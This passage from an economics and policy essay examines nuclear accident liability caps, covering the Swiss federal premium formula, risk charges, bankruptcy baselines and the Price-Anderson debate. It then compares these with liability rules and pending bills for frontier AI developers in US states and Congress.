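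The government put the all-or-nothing model into force in 2022, and it soon produced strange results. The premium for Mühleberg, which had shut down, was higher than those for Gösgen and Leibstadt, which were still running. When officials tested the calculation, they found that the federal premium rose whether private premiums went up or down. UVEK concluded that the method needed to be replaced.

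### A formula with an explicit risk charge

The new formula comes from the actuarial firm Prime Re Solutions. The Swiss cabinet's draft nuclear liability ordinance (*Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung*, KHV) would put it into effect on January 1, 2027 and refund any overpayments since 2023.

The calculation begins with 383 accident scenarios, each with a frequency and a cost. Actuaries sort them by installation, cause and type of damage, which gives 120 separate categories. In each category, λ is the sum of the scenario frequencies, and so the expected number of accidents a year. The full loss X follows a Pareto curve, the type that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to past accidents:

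P(X > x) = (T / x)^α

T is the smallest loss on the curve, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The insured loss Y is the part of X that falls within the government's layer. For rare, independent accidents, the yearly total has an average of λE[Y] and a variance of λE[Y²]. The premium is

P = λE[Y] + 0.25 × √(λE[Y²])

The law adds 10 percent for the cost of handling claims.

The second term, the risk charge, makes up nearly the whole premium for rare accidents. Suppose an act of war has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a release that exhausts the cover of about 1.23 billion francs. The expected loss is 12,300 francs a year, and the risk charge is 970,000 francs. When every accident exhausts the cover, the risk charge is 0.25 / √λ times the expected loss, where λ is the expected number of accidents a year. In this example, it is 79 times the expected loss.

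The federal cover applies to the following:

- damage from war, up to the full €1.2 billion
- the upper half of the cover for damage from radiation within the legal limits
- claims that victims bring after private cover has expired, which happens 10 or 20 years after the event depending on the case
- claims that they bring after the operator's own liability ends at 30 years.

Private insurers once excluded part or all of the risk from natural disasters and terrorism. They now cover both up to the full amount, so the range of insurable risks can change.

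The federal cover for all Swiss nuclear installations and shipments cost 2.176 million francs in 2025. UVEK expects the new formula to lower the total for installations by less than 10 percent. The waste store at Würenlingen would pay much more, the three operating plants slightly less, and the research institutes and Mühleberg much less. Schmeiser's figures for new reactors imply that insuring all of the country's nuclear power against every kind of accident would cost 2,700 to 27,000 francs a year. Operators would still pay far more than that under the new formula, although the federal cover insures only a few risks. Reasons for the difference include the age of the plants, the danger of war and the risk charge.

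The Social Democratic Party objects that lower premiums shift risk onto taxpayers while the danger of military attack is growing and plants are heading for more than 60 years of operation (SP Schweiz, 2026). Lower premiums do shift risk onto taxpayers, but a 10 percent cut reduces premiums by only about 218,000 francs a year. The fund that collects the premiums held 560 million francs at the end of 2025, less than half of what the government could owe after an attack. At the current rate and without interest, the fund would take about 300 years to reach the full amount. The party also compares the €1.2 billion of cover with the roughly $200 billion cost of Fukushima. That difference matters much more than the cut, because operators pay no premium for damage above the cover.

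### How far the Swiss formula can be trusted

Prime Re Solutions tested the formula by raising all accident frequencies by 50 percent, by using another version of the Pareto curve and by fixing α at 2. The calculated premiums changed little. They also roughly matched the premiums that the government and private insurers charged in 2024, although they tended to be slightly lower, and were far lower for the research institutes.

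The frequency test is mild. The risk charge depends on the square root of λ, so a 50 percent increase in λ should raise the charge by only about 22 percent, while the expected loss rises by 50 percent. A stable premium is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of expected loss is right.

The scenarios are a more serious weakness. Experts at swissnuclear, the plant operators' association, wrote them, and they are confidential. The nuclear safety inspectorate accepted them as a practical basis, but it could not assess the ones on war and terrorism and had very limited ability to judge the size of the damage. War is the largest risk in the federal cover, so the inputs most important to the government have been checked the least. The energy office planned an outside review of the damage figures during 2026. The experts wrote no scenarios for some categories, and those categories add nothing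 to the premium.

Most of the scenarios cost less than €1.2 billion, so they are adequate for pricing a layer that stops there but provide little information about larger accidents. The model also restricts α to between 1 and 3, the usual range for large insurance losses. Wheatley and colleagues found a value of 0.55 for the costs of nuclear accidents. With α at 2, one in 10,000 of the accidents that cost more than €1.2 billion would cost more than €120 billion. The proportion is one in 100 with α at 1, and one in 13 with α at 0.55. Extending the Swiss curves beyond the cover would therefore mean assuming that catastrophes are rare.

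The size of the risk charge is a matter of judgment. Insurers usually keep their percentage secret, but Prime Re Solutions says that in practice it ranges from 10 to 100 percent of the standard deviation. The energy office chose 25 percent because, for similar risks, it gives about the same charge as the solvency rules that Swiss insurers must follow. An independent reviewer found the figure plausible.

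### What the charge does to other estimates

The table applies the 25 percent charge to estimates from earlier sections. The first row uses the Congressional Budget Office's stated probability and loss, and the second uses its published expected loss, which implies a higher probability. The last row uses the rate of two large releases in 20,000 reactor-years and a loss of $184 billion above the cap. The conversion to cents is for a 1-gigawatt reactor.

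| Basis | Probability per reactor-year | Expected loss | Risk charge | Total per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office, stated inputs | 3 in 100 million | $15,000 | $22 million | 0.3¢ |
| Budget office, published result | 1.2 in a million | $600,000 | $137 million | 1.7¢ |
| Accident record | 1 in 10,000 | $18.4 million | $460 million | 6.1¢ |

The expected losses differ by a factor of 1,200, but the totals differ only by a factor of 22. A risk charge raises every estimate, and it narrows the gap between them because it depends on the square root of the probability. But the charge is proportional to the loss, so the worst-case figure becomes more important than the accident frequency. In the second row, a charge of 10 percent would be $55 million and one of 100 percent would be $548 million.

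These totals assume that an insurer prices each reactor separately. If one insurer covered all 94 American reactors and their accidents were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be √94, or 9.7, times that of one reactor. The charge in the second row would fall from $137 million to $14 million per reactor, and the total to about 0.2 cents per kWh. Prime Re Solutions describes the same effect for shipments of nuclear material, where the premium per shipment falls as the number of shipments rises. Even with pooling, the insurer would still need to be able to make a single $500 billion payment. The energy office chose the 25 percent charge for much smaller sums, so the $137 million shows the possible scale of the charge but is not a market price.

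A risk charge also changes the accident probabilities that economists infer from premiums. If the old Swiss premium of 1.5 million francs for 1 billion of cover was entirely expected loss, the implied frequency is one in 667. If it included a 25 percent risk charge, the frequency solves

λ + 0.25 × √λ = 0.0015

which gives about one in 29,000. That agrees much better with a record of one Fukushima in 20,000 reactor-years. The same correction moves Denenberg's one in 1,700 to about one in 190,000.

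Three Mile Island is evidence against making the full correction. The premiums for damage of that size implied one accident in 1,060 reactor-years if they included no risk charge, and one in about 72,000 if they did. At the lower frequency, the chance of such an accident in the first 500 American reactor-years was only 0.7 percent. Insurers probably charged less than 25 percent for sums they could easily afford, which would make their premiums a better guide to small accidents than to large ones.

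### Whether a government should charge for risk

A private insurer needs a risk charge because a catastrophe could bankrupt it, but a government may not need one because it can divide the loss among millions of taxpayers. Prime Re Solutions rejected a premium equal to the expected loss. It doubted that taxpayers would want to support nuclear operators in this way, objected that the government would undercut private insurers, and argued that taxpayers would pay whatever an accident cost beyond the expected loss.

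The objection about undercutting is weak for war damage, since no private insurer covers it. The argument about taxpayers is only partly right. Taxpayers would have to pay a large sum after an accident, but a premium equal to the true expected loss would repay them on average over a very long period. It would not compensate them for bearing the uncertainty.

The Arrow–Lind theorem, a result in public economics from 1970, shows when that uncertainty costs almost nothing. Suppose a government divides a risk with variance V equally among n people. Each person's share has a variance of V / n². For small risks, the cost of bearing it is about half that variance multiplied by a measure of the person's risk aversion, A. Adding up the cost for all n people gives

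n × ½ × A × V / n² = A × V / (2n)

As n grows, the total approaches zero.

The budget office's example shows how small the charge for bearing risk can be. A $500 billion loss divided among 130 million American households is about $3,850 each. Suppose each household has resources of $500,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2, which means that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to it if its resources are halved. Bearing the risk then costs all the households together about $4,600 a year, on top of the expected loss of $600,000. The Swiss formula adds $137 million for the same risk, which is far too high for a government that spreads the loss this widely.

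The theorem applies only if the government spreads the loss, which American law doesn't guarantee. If compensation is incomplete, people near the plant bear much larger losses. With a relative risk aversion of 2, removing a rare risk of losing a fraction f of one's resources is worth 1 / (1 − f) times the expected loss. The table uses this multiplier for the same $500 billion accident.

| Households sharing the loss equally | Loss per household | Multiplier | Value of removing the risk, per reactor-year |
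|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | $3,850 | 1.01 | $605,000 |
| 10 million | $50,000 | 1.1 | $667,000 |
| 2 million | $250,000 | 2 | $1.2 million |
| 1.25 million | $400,000 | 5 | $3 million |
| 1.05 million | $476,000 | 21 | $12.6 million |

Risk aversion matters a great deal only when victims lose most of what they have. They would have to lose 99.6 percent of it to reach the Swiss formula's total. Greater risk aversion would raise the multipliers, and at a coefficient of 3 the multiplier for losing 80 percent of one's resources is 15 instead of 5. The calculation counts deaths and illness only as sums of money.

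*The external costs of nucleair power*, a study by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, calculated how different degrees of risk aversion affect uninsured accident costs. Without risk aversion, the costs came to several million euros a year for one plant. With it, they could be dozens of times higher. If the starting figure were €3 million and the multiplier 24, the result would be €72 million a year, or about 0.9 euro cents per kWh for a 1-gigawatt reactor. But with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a multiplier of 24 implies that victims lose about 96 percent of their resources, which is a reasonable assumption for uncompensated families near the plant but not for taxpayers. CE Delft noted that very little is known about the actual values of risk aversion.

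The theorem also requires the loss to be unrelated to how well off people are otherwise. An accident caused by a pump failure roughly meets this condition. War damage does not, because a country under attack would have to pay for a ruined reactor when its people were already much poorer. The Swiss government therefore has a good reason to charge more than the expected loss for the main risk it insures, although this does not justify 25 percent of the standard deviation or any other particular figure.

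A loss can also be too large to spread easily. The Leipzig study's loss of €6,090 billion would cost each of Germany's roughly 40 million households about €152,000. If each household had resources of €500,000, the multiplier would be 1.4, raising the expected loss from €61 million to €88 million a year. Even then, spreading the loss across the country would keep the cost of risk far below the study's €19.5 billion.

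The cap can therefore be worth much more to an operator than it costs the public. An operator that had to buy full cover would pay the insurer's risk charge, so its saving from the cap includes that charge. The public's cost is close to the expected loss if the government compensates everyone and spreads the cost across taxpayers, and several times higher if it leaves victims uncompensated. The operator's saving is the right measure of the subsidy only if the operator would have bought full cover without the cap. It might instead have run the reactor uninsured and gone bankrupt after an accident.

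## What operators would pay if there were no cap

Most estimates compare the cap with a world in which the operator pays for all the damage. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, defined the subsidy as the saving on a premium for full cover. But without a cap, an operator, like most companies, would pay only until it went bankrupt. Victims or the government would bear the rest, as they do now. If the baseline is bankruptcy instead of full payment, the subsidy estimate based on the accident record can fall from $18.4 million to $2.4 million per reactor-year.

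### Bankruptcy as the alternative to the cap

At a hearing in January 2002, senators who disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act agreed that an operator could not pay more than it had. Harry Reid, who wanted a new system, expected that after a catastrophe the utility "would simply go bankrupt first," according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (2003). Bob Smith, who was sponsoring the Act's renewal, thought that without it a company's assets would limit what victims received.

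Suppose a company has $40 billion of assets and one of its reactors causes $200 billion of damage. With a $16 billion cap, the industry pays $16 billion. Without the cap or the shared premiums, and ignoring insurance, the company pays $40 billion and goes bankrupt. The cap therefore saves $24 billion, the difference between the company's assets and the cap. Victims or the state bear the other $160 billion with or without the cap. An estimate that assumes full payment includes that $160 billion in the subsidy, for a total of $184 billion.

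If A is the value of the company's assets, L the damage and C the cap, the subsidy measured against bankruptcy is

S = E[min(L, A) − min(L, C)]

At a rate of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, this comes to $2.4 million per reactor-year, or 0.03 cents per kWh. Adding the Swiss government's 25 percent risk charge raises this figure to $62 million and the full-payment estimate to $478 million.

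The bankruptcy baseline also makes the worst case much less important. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, valued 64,000 deaths from a meltdown at Indian Point, near New York City, at $384 billion. A company with $40 billion would lose no more in that accident than in an accident costing half as much. The table applies both baselines to the curve that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to past accidents.

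| Worst-case ceiling | Subsidy if the baseline is full payment | Subsidy if the company can pay $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1.9 million | $0.8 million |
| $2 trillion | $8.7 million | $1.0 million |
| $20 trillion | $28 million | $1.1 million |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold multiplies the full-payment estimate by 15 but the bankruptcy estimate by only about 1.5. Both A and the accident frequency remain uncertain. Horst pointed out that an accident can destroy the company's main asset, so A should be the amount the company could still pay afterwards. For a company that owns a single reactor, that amount may be little more than its insurance.

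A government may also keep an operator from going bankrupt. Japan had no liability cap in 2011, and the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, insisted on no limit to what the Fukushima operator, TEPCO, owed. The business federation Keidanren wanted taxpayers to pay, according to The Washington Times (2011). TEPCO remained liable, but the state kept it in business with interest-free money. If operators expect such a rescue, removing the cap costs them less than their assets would suggest.

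The right baseline depends on the question. An estimate of the cap's value to a company should compare what the company pays under the cap with what it would pay without one. An estimate of the accident risk that nuclear power imposes on other people should count all uncompensated losses, but some of these would go uncompensated even without the cap, because bankruptcy and limited liability protect companies in every industry.

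Full payment is still a reasonable baseline if compulsory insurance would replace the cap. Reid argued that Congress should not let nuclear plants operate without adequate cover. Under that rule a company couldn't rely on bankruptcy, because it would need cover for the full loss before starting its reactor. But private insurers sell only $500 million of cover per site, so plants might close rather than pay premiums for full cover.

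### Horst's comparison of profits

Horst's dissertation, which corrected the premium-based estimates, also contains a model of how operators respond to a cap. An operator spends money on safety, and more spending makes an accident less likely. The operator chooses the amount that gives it the highest profit after its expected liability. Horst defined the subsidy as the operator's profit with the cap minus its profit without it:

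S = (x₁ − x₀) + p₀(A − C) − (p₀ − p₁)A

Here x is yearly safety spending and p is the yearly probability of an accident. The subscript 0 means with the cap, and 1 means without it. The operator gains what it saves on safety and the expected value of the layer between the cap and its assets. The last term corrects for the accidents that higher safety spending would have prevented without the cap. (An early chapter of the dissertation reverses the signs, but a later one has them right.)

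An example shows the size of these effects. Suppose that doubling safety spending halves the probability of an accident, and that an operator with $40 billion at stake would spend $4 million a year and have an accident once in 10,000 years. If its liability stops at $16 billion, its most profitable choice is to spend $2.53 million, and accidents happen once in 6,300 years. In millions of dollars a year, the subsidy is

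1.47 + 3.79 − 2.32 = 2.94

Multiplying the $24 billion layer by the accident probability gives $3.79 million using the probability with the cap and $2.4 million using the probability without it. The true value lies between these figures, as it always does when the operator is free to choose its safety spending. Such an operator could leave its spending unchanged under the cap, so the cap can't reduce its profit, although Horst called the net effect on profit ambiguous.

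In this example, if each accident causes $200 billion of damage, the cap raises the expected loss to victims and the state from $16 million to $29 million a year. That $13 million increase is more than four times the operator's gain, so an estimate of the subsidy can be small even where the cap does a lot of harm.

How far operators cut safety spending is less clear. If the regulator decides the spending and would require the same amount with or without a cap, the first and last terms disappear and the subsidy is the probability times the layer. In the court case over Canada's cap, Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo showed the utility Ontario Hydro had some discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. He was confident that the cap raised the risk of an accident, but he could not tell whether by 13 percent or 35 percent, as Regulation reported.

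American liability law gives an individual operator even less reason to spend than it has in the model, because the $16 billion is pooled across the industry and the company that has the accident pays only a small share. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* goes too far in saying that this pooling leaves operators with no incentive to consider the financial cost of hazards at their own plants, since the owner also loses its reactor in an accident. Cleaning up the damaged unit at Three Mile Island cost an estimated $433 million, and retraining and improvements for the surviving unit reportedly cost $250 million. After a near-accident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the fine was about $6 million, but replacement power and repairs reportedly cost the owner hundreds of millions.

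These costs encourage owners to protect the plant, but they don't depend on how many people live nearby. Horst cited earlier work by Dubin and Rothwell that fits this pattern. Operators of less reliable plants were quicker to install safety equipment, but operators in densely populated areas were not. The evidence is only suggestive because regulators also influenced those decisions.

Regulation can make the subsidy negative. In some versions of Horst's model, regulators respond to a low cap by requiring more safety spending, which uses up the operator's savings. Operators that could do little damage would then prefer a higher cap with lighter regulation. The result assumes that regulators choose rules to maximize public welfare, and Horst doubted that real liability limits are set that way.

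In the model, the subsidy also has an upper limit. If a plant would close without the cap, the cap is worth the profit that the owner would lose by closing it, however large the possible damage. At the reported profit of €1 million a day, a German reactor earned €365 million a year. The Leipzig actuaries' €19.5 billion premium is 53 times that amount, and the owner would have shut the reactor down long before paying it.

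The ceiling is somewhat higher when closing the plant is expensive, because an owner may accept losses for a while to postpone dismantling costs. This ceiling limits only the owner's benefit. If the reactor kept running, the public would still bear nearly all of the expected damage, because the owner could pay only a small part of the €6,090 billion loss the actuaries assumed.

### Whether victims receive more under the Act

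Geoffrey Rothwell helped produce the best-known estimate based on full payment, but he later defended the Price-Anderson Act by comparing it with bankruptcy. Rothwell (2002) concluded in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* that there had been "no direct subsidy" of the industry. According to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, he argued that companies in other hazardous industries buy what insurance they can and risk bankruptcy for the rest. Many nuclear companies were worth less than the Price-Anderson limit, so their victims would have received less under ordinary law.

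Brown (2021), writing for a group of contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, similarly warned that compensation would be less predictable, slower and possibly inadequate without the Act.

The argument is correct for small companies but not for large ones. The table shows what victims of a $200 billion accident would receive. As before, the figures for ordinary bankruptcy exclude the company's own insurance.

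| Rule | Company with $10 billion | Company with $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Present Act | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Ordinary bankruptcy | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Shared premiums without a cap | $26 billion | $56 billion |

In the small-company case, the Act costs the industry $6 billion more than bankruptcy would, so the subsidy to the industry as a whole is negative. The failing company still benefits, because it pays $166 million for each reactor it owns and keeps most of its $10 billion, while other owners provide nearly all the money for victims. Critics of the cap are concerned with whose assets it protects, whereas Rothwell was looking at how much victims receive.

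The main objection to using Rothwell's argument to defend the cap is that the extra compensation comes from the pool of shared premiums and doesn't require a cap, as the last row of the table shows. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works at its hearing *Renewal of the Price Anderson Act* (2002) that Congress could keep the shared premiums and remove the limit. The failing company's assets would then be available once the premiums ran out, and victims would receive more than under either of the other rules, whatever the company's size.

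Bradford wanted owners to keep paying the yearly premium until victims had been fully compensated. At today's maximum of about $2.3 billion a year for the whole industry, paying off a $200 billion accident would take 85 years. Most of the victims would be dead by then, and many of the reactors would have closed. His proposal would need much larger yearly payments to provide anything close to prompt compensation.

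The pool may also deliver less than its nominal value. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the current premiums and the first $500 million of insurance are worth about $13 billion, still more than the small company's $10 billion. In an older calculation, Earth Track, a research group on energy subsidies, put the pool's present value at roughly $7.6 billion and expected owners to pay less than they owed. One reason, according to a witness before the US Senate, is that an accident could lead to shutdowns across the industry, leaving owners of several reactors without the revenue to pay their premiums.

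A parent company can add to this risk by putting each reactor in a separate subsidiary that owns little else. According to a set of findings on the NRC's website, such subsidiaries may be unable to pay retrospective premiums, and the agency lacks the authority to make a bankrupt licensee pay them. If the subsidiary has no other assets and courts can't hold the parent liable, removing the cap adds almost nothing to what victims receive. The cap is then worth very little to the owner, even though the uncompensated damage may be enormous.

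### What investors and suppliers have demanded

Industry leaders and politicians have said for decades that private companies would not build reactors without a cap. The White House memorandum *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974), written for President Gerald Ford, described the threat of enormous claims without the Price-Anderson Act as "a major, if not fatal, obstacle." Vice President Dick Cheney later said that unless Congress renewed the act, "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants."

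Heyes and Liston-Heyes reported that in 1994 Charles Bair, a vice president of the Canadian utility New Brunswick Power, stated that the liability cap had been a prerequisite for the utility's decision to build its Point Lepreau plant. This is better evidence than a forecast about the whole industry, because it concerns a decision the company had already made. But Bair spoke while the cap was being challenged in court, when the industry had good reason to emphasize its importance.

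Testimony in Washington was less emphatic. Bradford noticed that most witnesses who supported renewal in the House in 2001 said little or nothing about the liability limit. They wanted to keep the shared insurance. Two witnesses endorsed the limit but offered no proof that the industry still needed it. An opponent of renewal made the strongest claim that nuclear power depended on the limit.

Investors' refusals to commit money are more informative than statements to lawmakers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump, Takaichi Unveil $40 Billion US Nuclear Project* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American and Japanese governments announced a plan for GE Vernova and Hitachi to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama for up to $40 billion. Japan would provide funding as part of a $550 billion investment pledge.

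By July the plan had stalled over liability. The Financial Times reported on July 23 that Japanese officials feared their lenders might have to pay for a meltdown in the United States (excerpted in nuclear-news, *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had assured them verbally that the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation would not be liable, but Japan wanted a binding written promise, which could take months or years to settle.

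According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Commerce Department replied that the project's structure left Japan with no liability and that its lawyers had explained why to Japanese officials in a written presentation. Japan still insisted on resolving the issue before anyone asked its lenders for money. Two gas power projects from the same investment program, worth $33 billion, were moving forward slowly. This suggests that nuclear liability was a real obstacle and not just an excuse to delay the whole program.

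The dispute provides little information about the value of the American cap, which was already in force. The Act's financial protection is meant to cover anyone liable for a nuclear accident, not only the operator, so the lenders' main concern seems to have been legal certainty. They might also have had to pay victims, so they could have lost far more than they lent. A bank that can lose only its loan needs very little extra interest to cover the risk of an accident. If the chance of an accident wiping out the borrower is 1 in 10,000 each year, an extra 0.01 percentage points is enough, or $1 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

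Suppliers reacted differently to India's 2010 liability act. The act made the plant operator responsible for compensation but let it seek money from suppliers in some cases, according to Reuters' *Factbox*. The New Indian Express' *UPA should not dilute nuclear liability law* (2011) reports that the United States considered the potential liability too high for its companies, while France and Russia were less rigid. French and Russian reactor builders were state-owned, unlike American suppliers, so they may have expected their governments to absorb a large claim. The difference in their demands therefore reflects who would bear the loss more than how likely an accident was.

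India replaced the law in December 2025. Under the new SHANTI Act, an operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage deliberately. New orders for American suppliers would be some evidence that liability had held them back. But the Act also opened nuclear power to private companies, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

A company that demands protection shows that it expects to benefit, but the benefit may be small. Suppose investors expect to earn $5 million a year more from a new reactor than they could earn elsewhere. If removing the cap would cost them $6 million a year, they won't build without it. By Horst's definition, the cap is then worth $5 million a year to them, the extra profit they would give up by not building. Cheney's statement could be true whether removing the cap would cost $6 million or $600 million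 a year.

A refusal to invest can also come from doubts about the law, as in the Japanese case. And companies have little reason to hold back when asking for protection that costs them nothing. Horst suggested that a more useful test is how much the industry would pay to keep the cap. Bradford proposed another test, in which a company that is confident its design could not cause more damage than the cap could volunteer to give up the limit. If the company was right, it would lose nothing.

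### The cap as compensation for other distortions

Some subsidies can be justified because they offset another distortion in the market. Economists call this the theory of the second best. Coal and gas plants also impose costs that they don't pay, mainly through pollution. If nuclear plants had to pay all their accident costs while coal and gas plants did not pay for their pollution, electricity companies might build too few reactors.

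The figures that Heyes and Liston-Heyes cited give this defense some support. A 1992 study for Ontario estimated the unpaid damage from efficient gas plants at 1.2 to 1.4 Canadian cents per kWh, and from a cleaner type of coal plant at 2.5 cents. The estimate of full payment based on the accident record is 0.23 American cents per kWh. Even allowing for differences in currency and date, the cap appears to offset only a fraction of the advantage gas plants get from not paying for their pollution. Heyes and Liston-Heyes were cautious about drawing policy conclusions from such comparisons, calling second-best economics "notoriously ambiguous."

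In Regulation, Heyes accepted that two market failures can partly cancel out, but argued that anyone who wants to keep one of them has to show that this happens. He thought the case for protecting a new industry was coherent in the 1950s and 1960s but hard to make for a mature industry in 2002. He also rejected Cheney's argument, because even if nobody would invest without the Act, that would not show that the investment was worth having.

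The cap is also a poor way to reward clean electricity, because its value depends on how much damage a plant could do. In the owners' safety studies that the NRC compiled, the expected loss above the cap from the costliest accident was $312,000 a year at Fermi 2 and zero at four other reactors. All of them produce low-carbon power, but the plant with the costliest possible accident benefits most. Bradford called the limit "less a subsidy of nuclear power than of nuclear catastrophe." He added that if Congress wanted to reward domestic supply and cleaner air, it should offer comparable support to other technologies that provided them.

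Heyes's alternative was for the government to give the industry "a big pot of cash" without limiting its liability. The cash would support operators without weakening their incentive to prevent accidents, as the cap does. Replacing the cap's value to 94 reactors would cost about $226 million a year if it is worth $2.4 million a year to each reactor, or $1.7 billion if it is worth $18.4 million. Congress would have to vote for that money openly, and Heyes wondered how the public would feel about it.

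## What limits the liability of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. As of December 2026, no American law caps what they owe after a large accident, and Congress has not required them to insure against one. What a developer would pay depends on what victims can prove in court and on how much money it has left.

### The laws in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York and Illinois, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These limits apply only to the fines, not to damages, so a company could owe its victims far more.

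According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under these laws, while California's law does not expressly bar them. The bar stops victims from suing a developer merely for failing to publish a required document. They can still sue for negligence under ordinary tort law.

Since January 2026, California law has also barred developers and users from arguing, as a defense, that the AI acted autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the claim. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts might struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to systems that behave unpredictably.

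The closest thing to a cap comes from a 1985 European directive on defective products, which lets EU countries limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Germany set its limit at 85 million euros. Victims who can prove negligence can claim more. Lawyers have also long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and does not let countries set such a limit. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

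### The Illinois bill to shield developers

Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offers the broadest protection that lawmakers have proposed. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. The bill is a safe harbor, meaning it would remove a company's liability if the company meets certain conditions. It applies to "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

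A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model's risks. The developer writes the protocol itself. The bill lists topics to cover, such as tests and risk thresholds, but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

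Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Publishing a safety plan gives outsiders something to check, but the bill would also protect a developer that was careless about a danger its plan never mentioned.

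The bill has not become law. The state senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted the law that imposes fines and also requires outside audits from 2028.

A safe harbor could require more than a published plan. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) discusses granting immunity in exchange for safeguards such as third-party audits and disclosure. It also considers no-fault funds, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Combining the two would protect developers and still compensate victims, but someone would have to finance the fund.

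### How a safe harbor differs from a cap

Under a cap, a company pays for damage up to the limit, however well or badly it behaved. Under a safe harbor, it pays nothing if it met the conditions and the full amount if it did not. The table shows what a developer would pay if a court would otherwise order $10 billion in damages.

| Rule | Developer met the conditions | Developer did not |
|---|---|---|
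| Ordinary liability | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap of $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Safe harbor | $0 | $10 billion |

Both kinds of protection reduce expected payments, so the same formula gives the value of either. Let J be what the developer would pay in a year without the protection, and K what it would pay with it:

S = E[J − K]

For a cap, J − K is the part of the payment above the limit. For a safe harbor, it is all of J if the developer meets the conditions and zero otherwise. If the developer in the example met the conditions in nine out of ten accidents, the safe harbor would save it an average of $9 billion per accident, the same as the $1 billion cap. J has to be what the developer would realistically pay, allowing for failed lawsuits and bankruptcy. Using the total damage instead would overstate the value of both the cap and the safe harbor.

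The Illinois bill would also create a sudden drop in liability as damage increases. A developer whose negligence let its AI cause $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one whose AI caused $1.1 billion might owe nothing. Under a nuclear-style cap, an operator never owes less for causing more damage.

### The RISE Act and Anthropic's draft

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a much narrower safe harbor. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on June 12, 2025. Its stated purpose is "to establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers." The immunity covers errors that occur when licensed professionals use AI in their work, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

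Under the RISE Act, a doctor who relied on a faulty AI diagnosis would remain responsible to the patient, but the developer might not be. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that this was blanket immunity, since developers would have to make public disclosures to qualify. The bill would do little to limit liability for an AI agent that attacked a company's network with no professional involved. It has no cosponsors, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no action after its introduction.

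The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 deals mainly with stopping dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the provisions she describes limits damages. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could leave victims with less evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

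### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Several federal proposals would increase developers' liability. None is law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | When a developer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Hawley, Durbin | It fails to take reasonable care and harm results | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | It fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills | Introduced in fall 2026 |
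| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Its model causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft from October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Its model takes unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft from December 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text also has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations." Companies can limit their liability by contract as well as by lobbying for a law.

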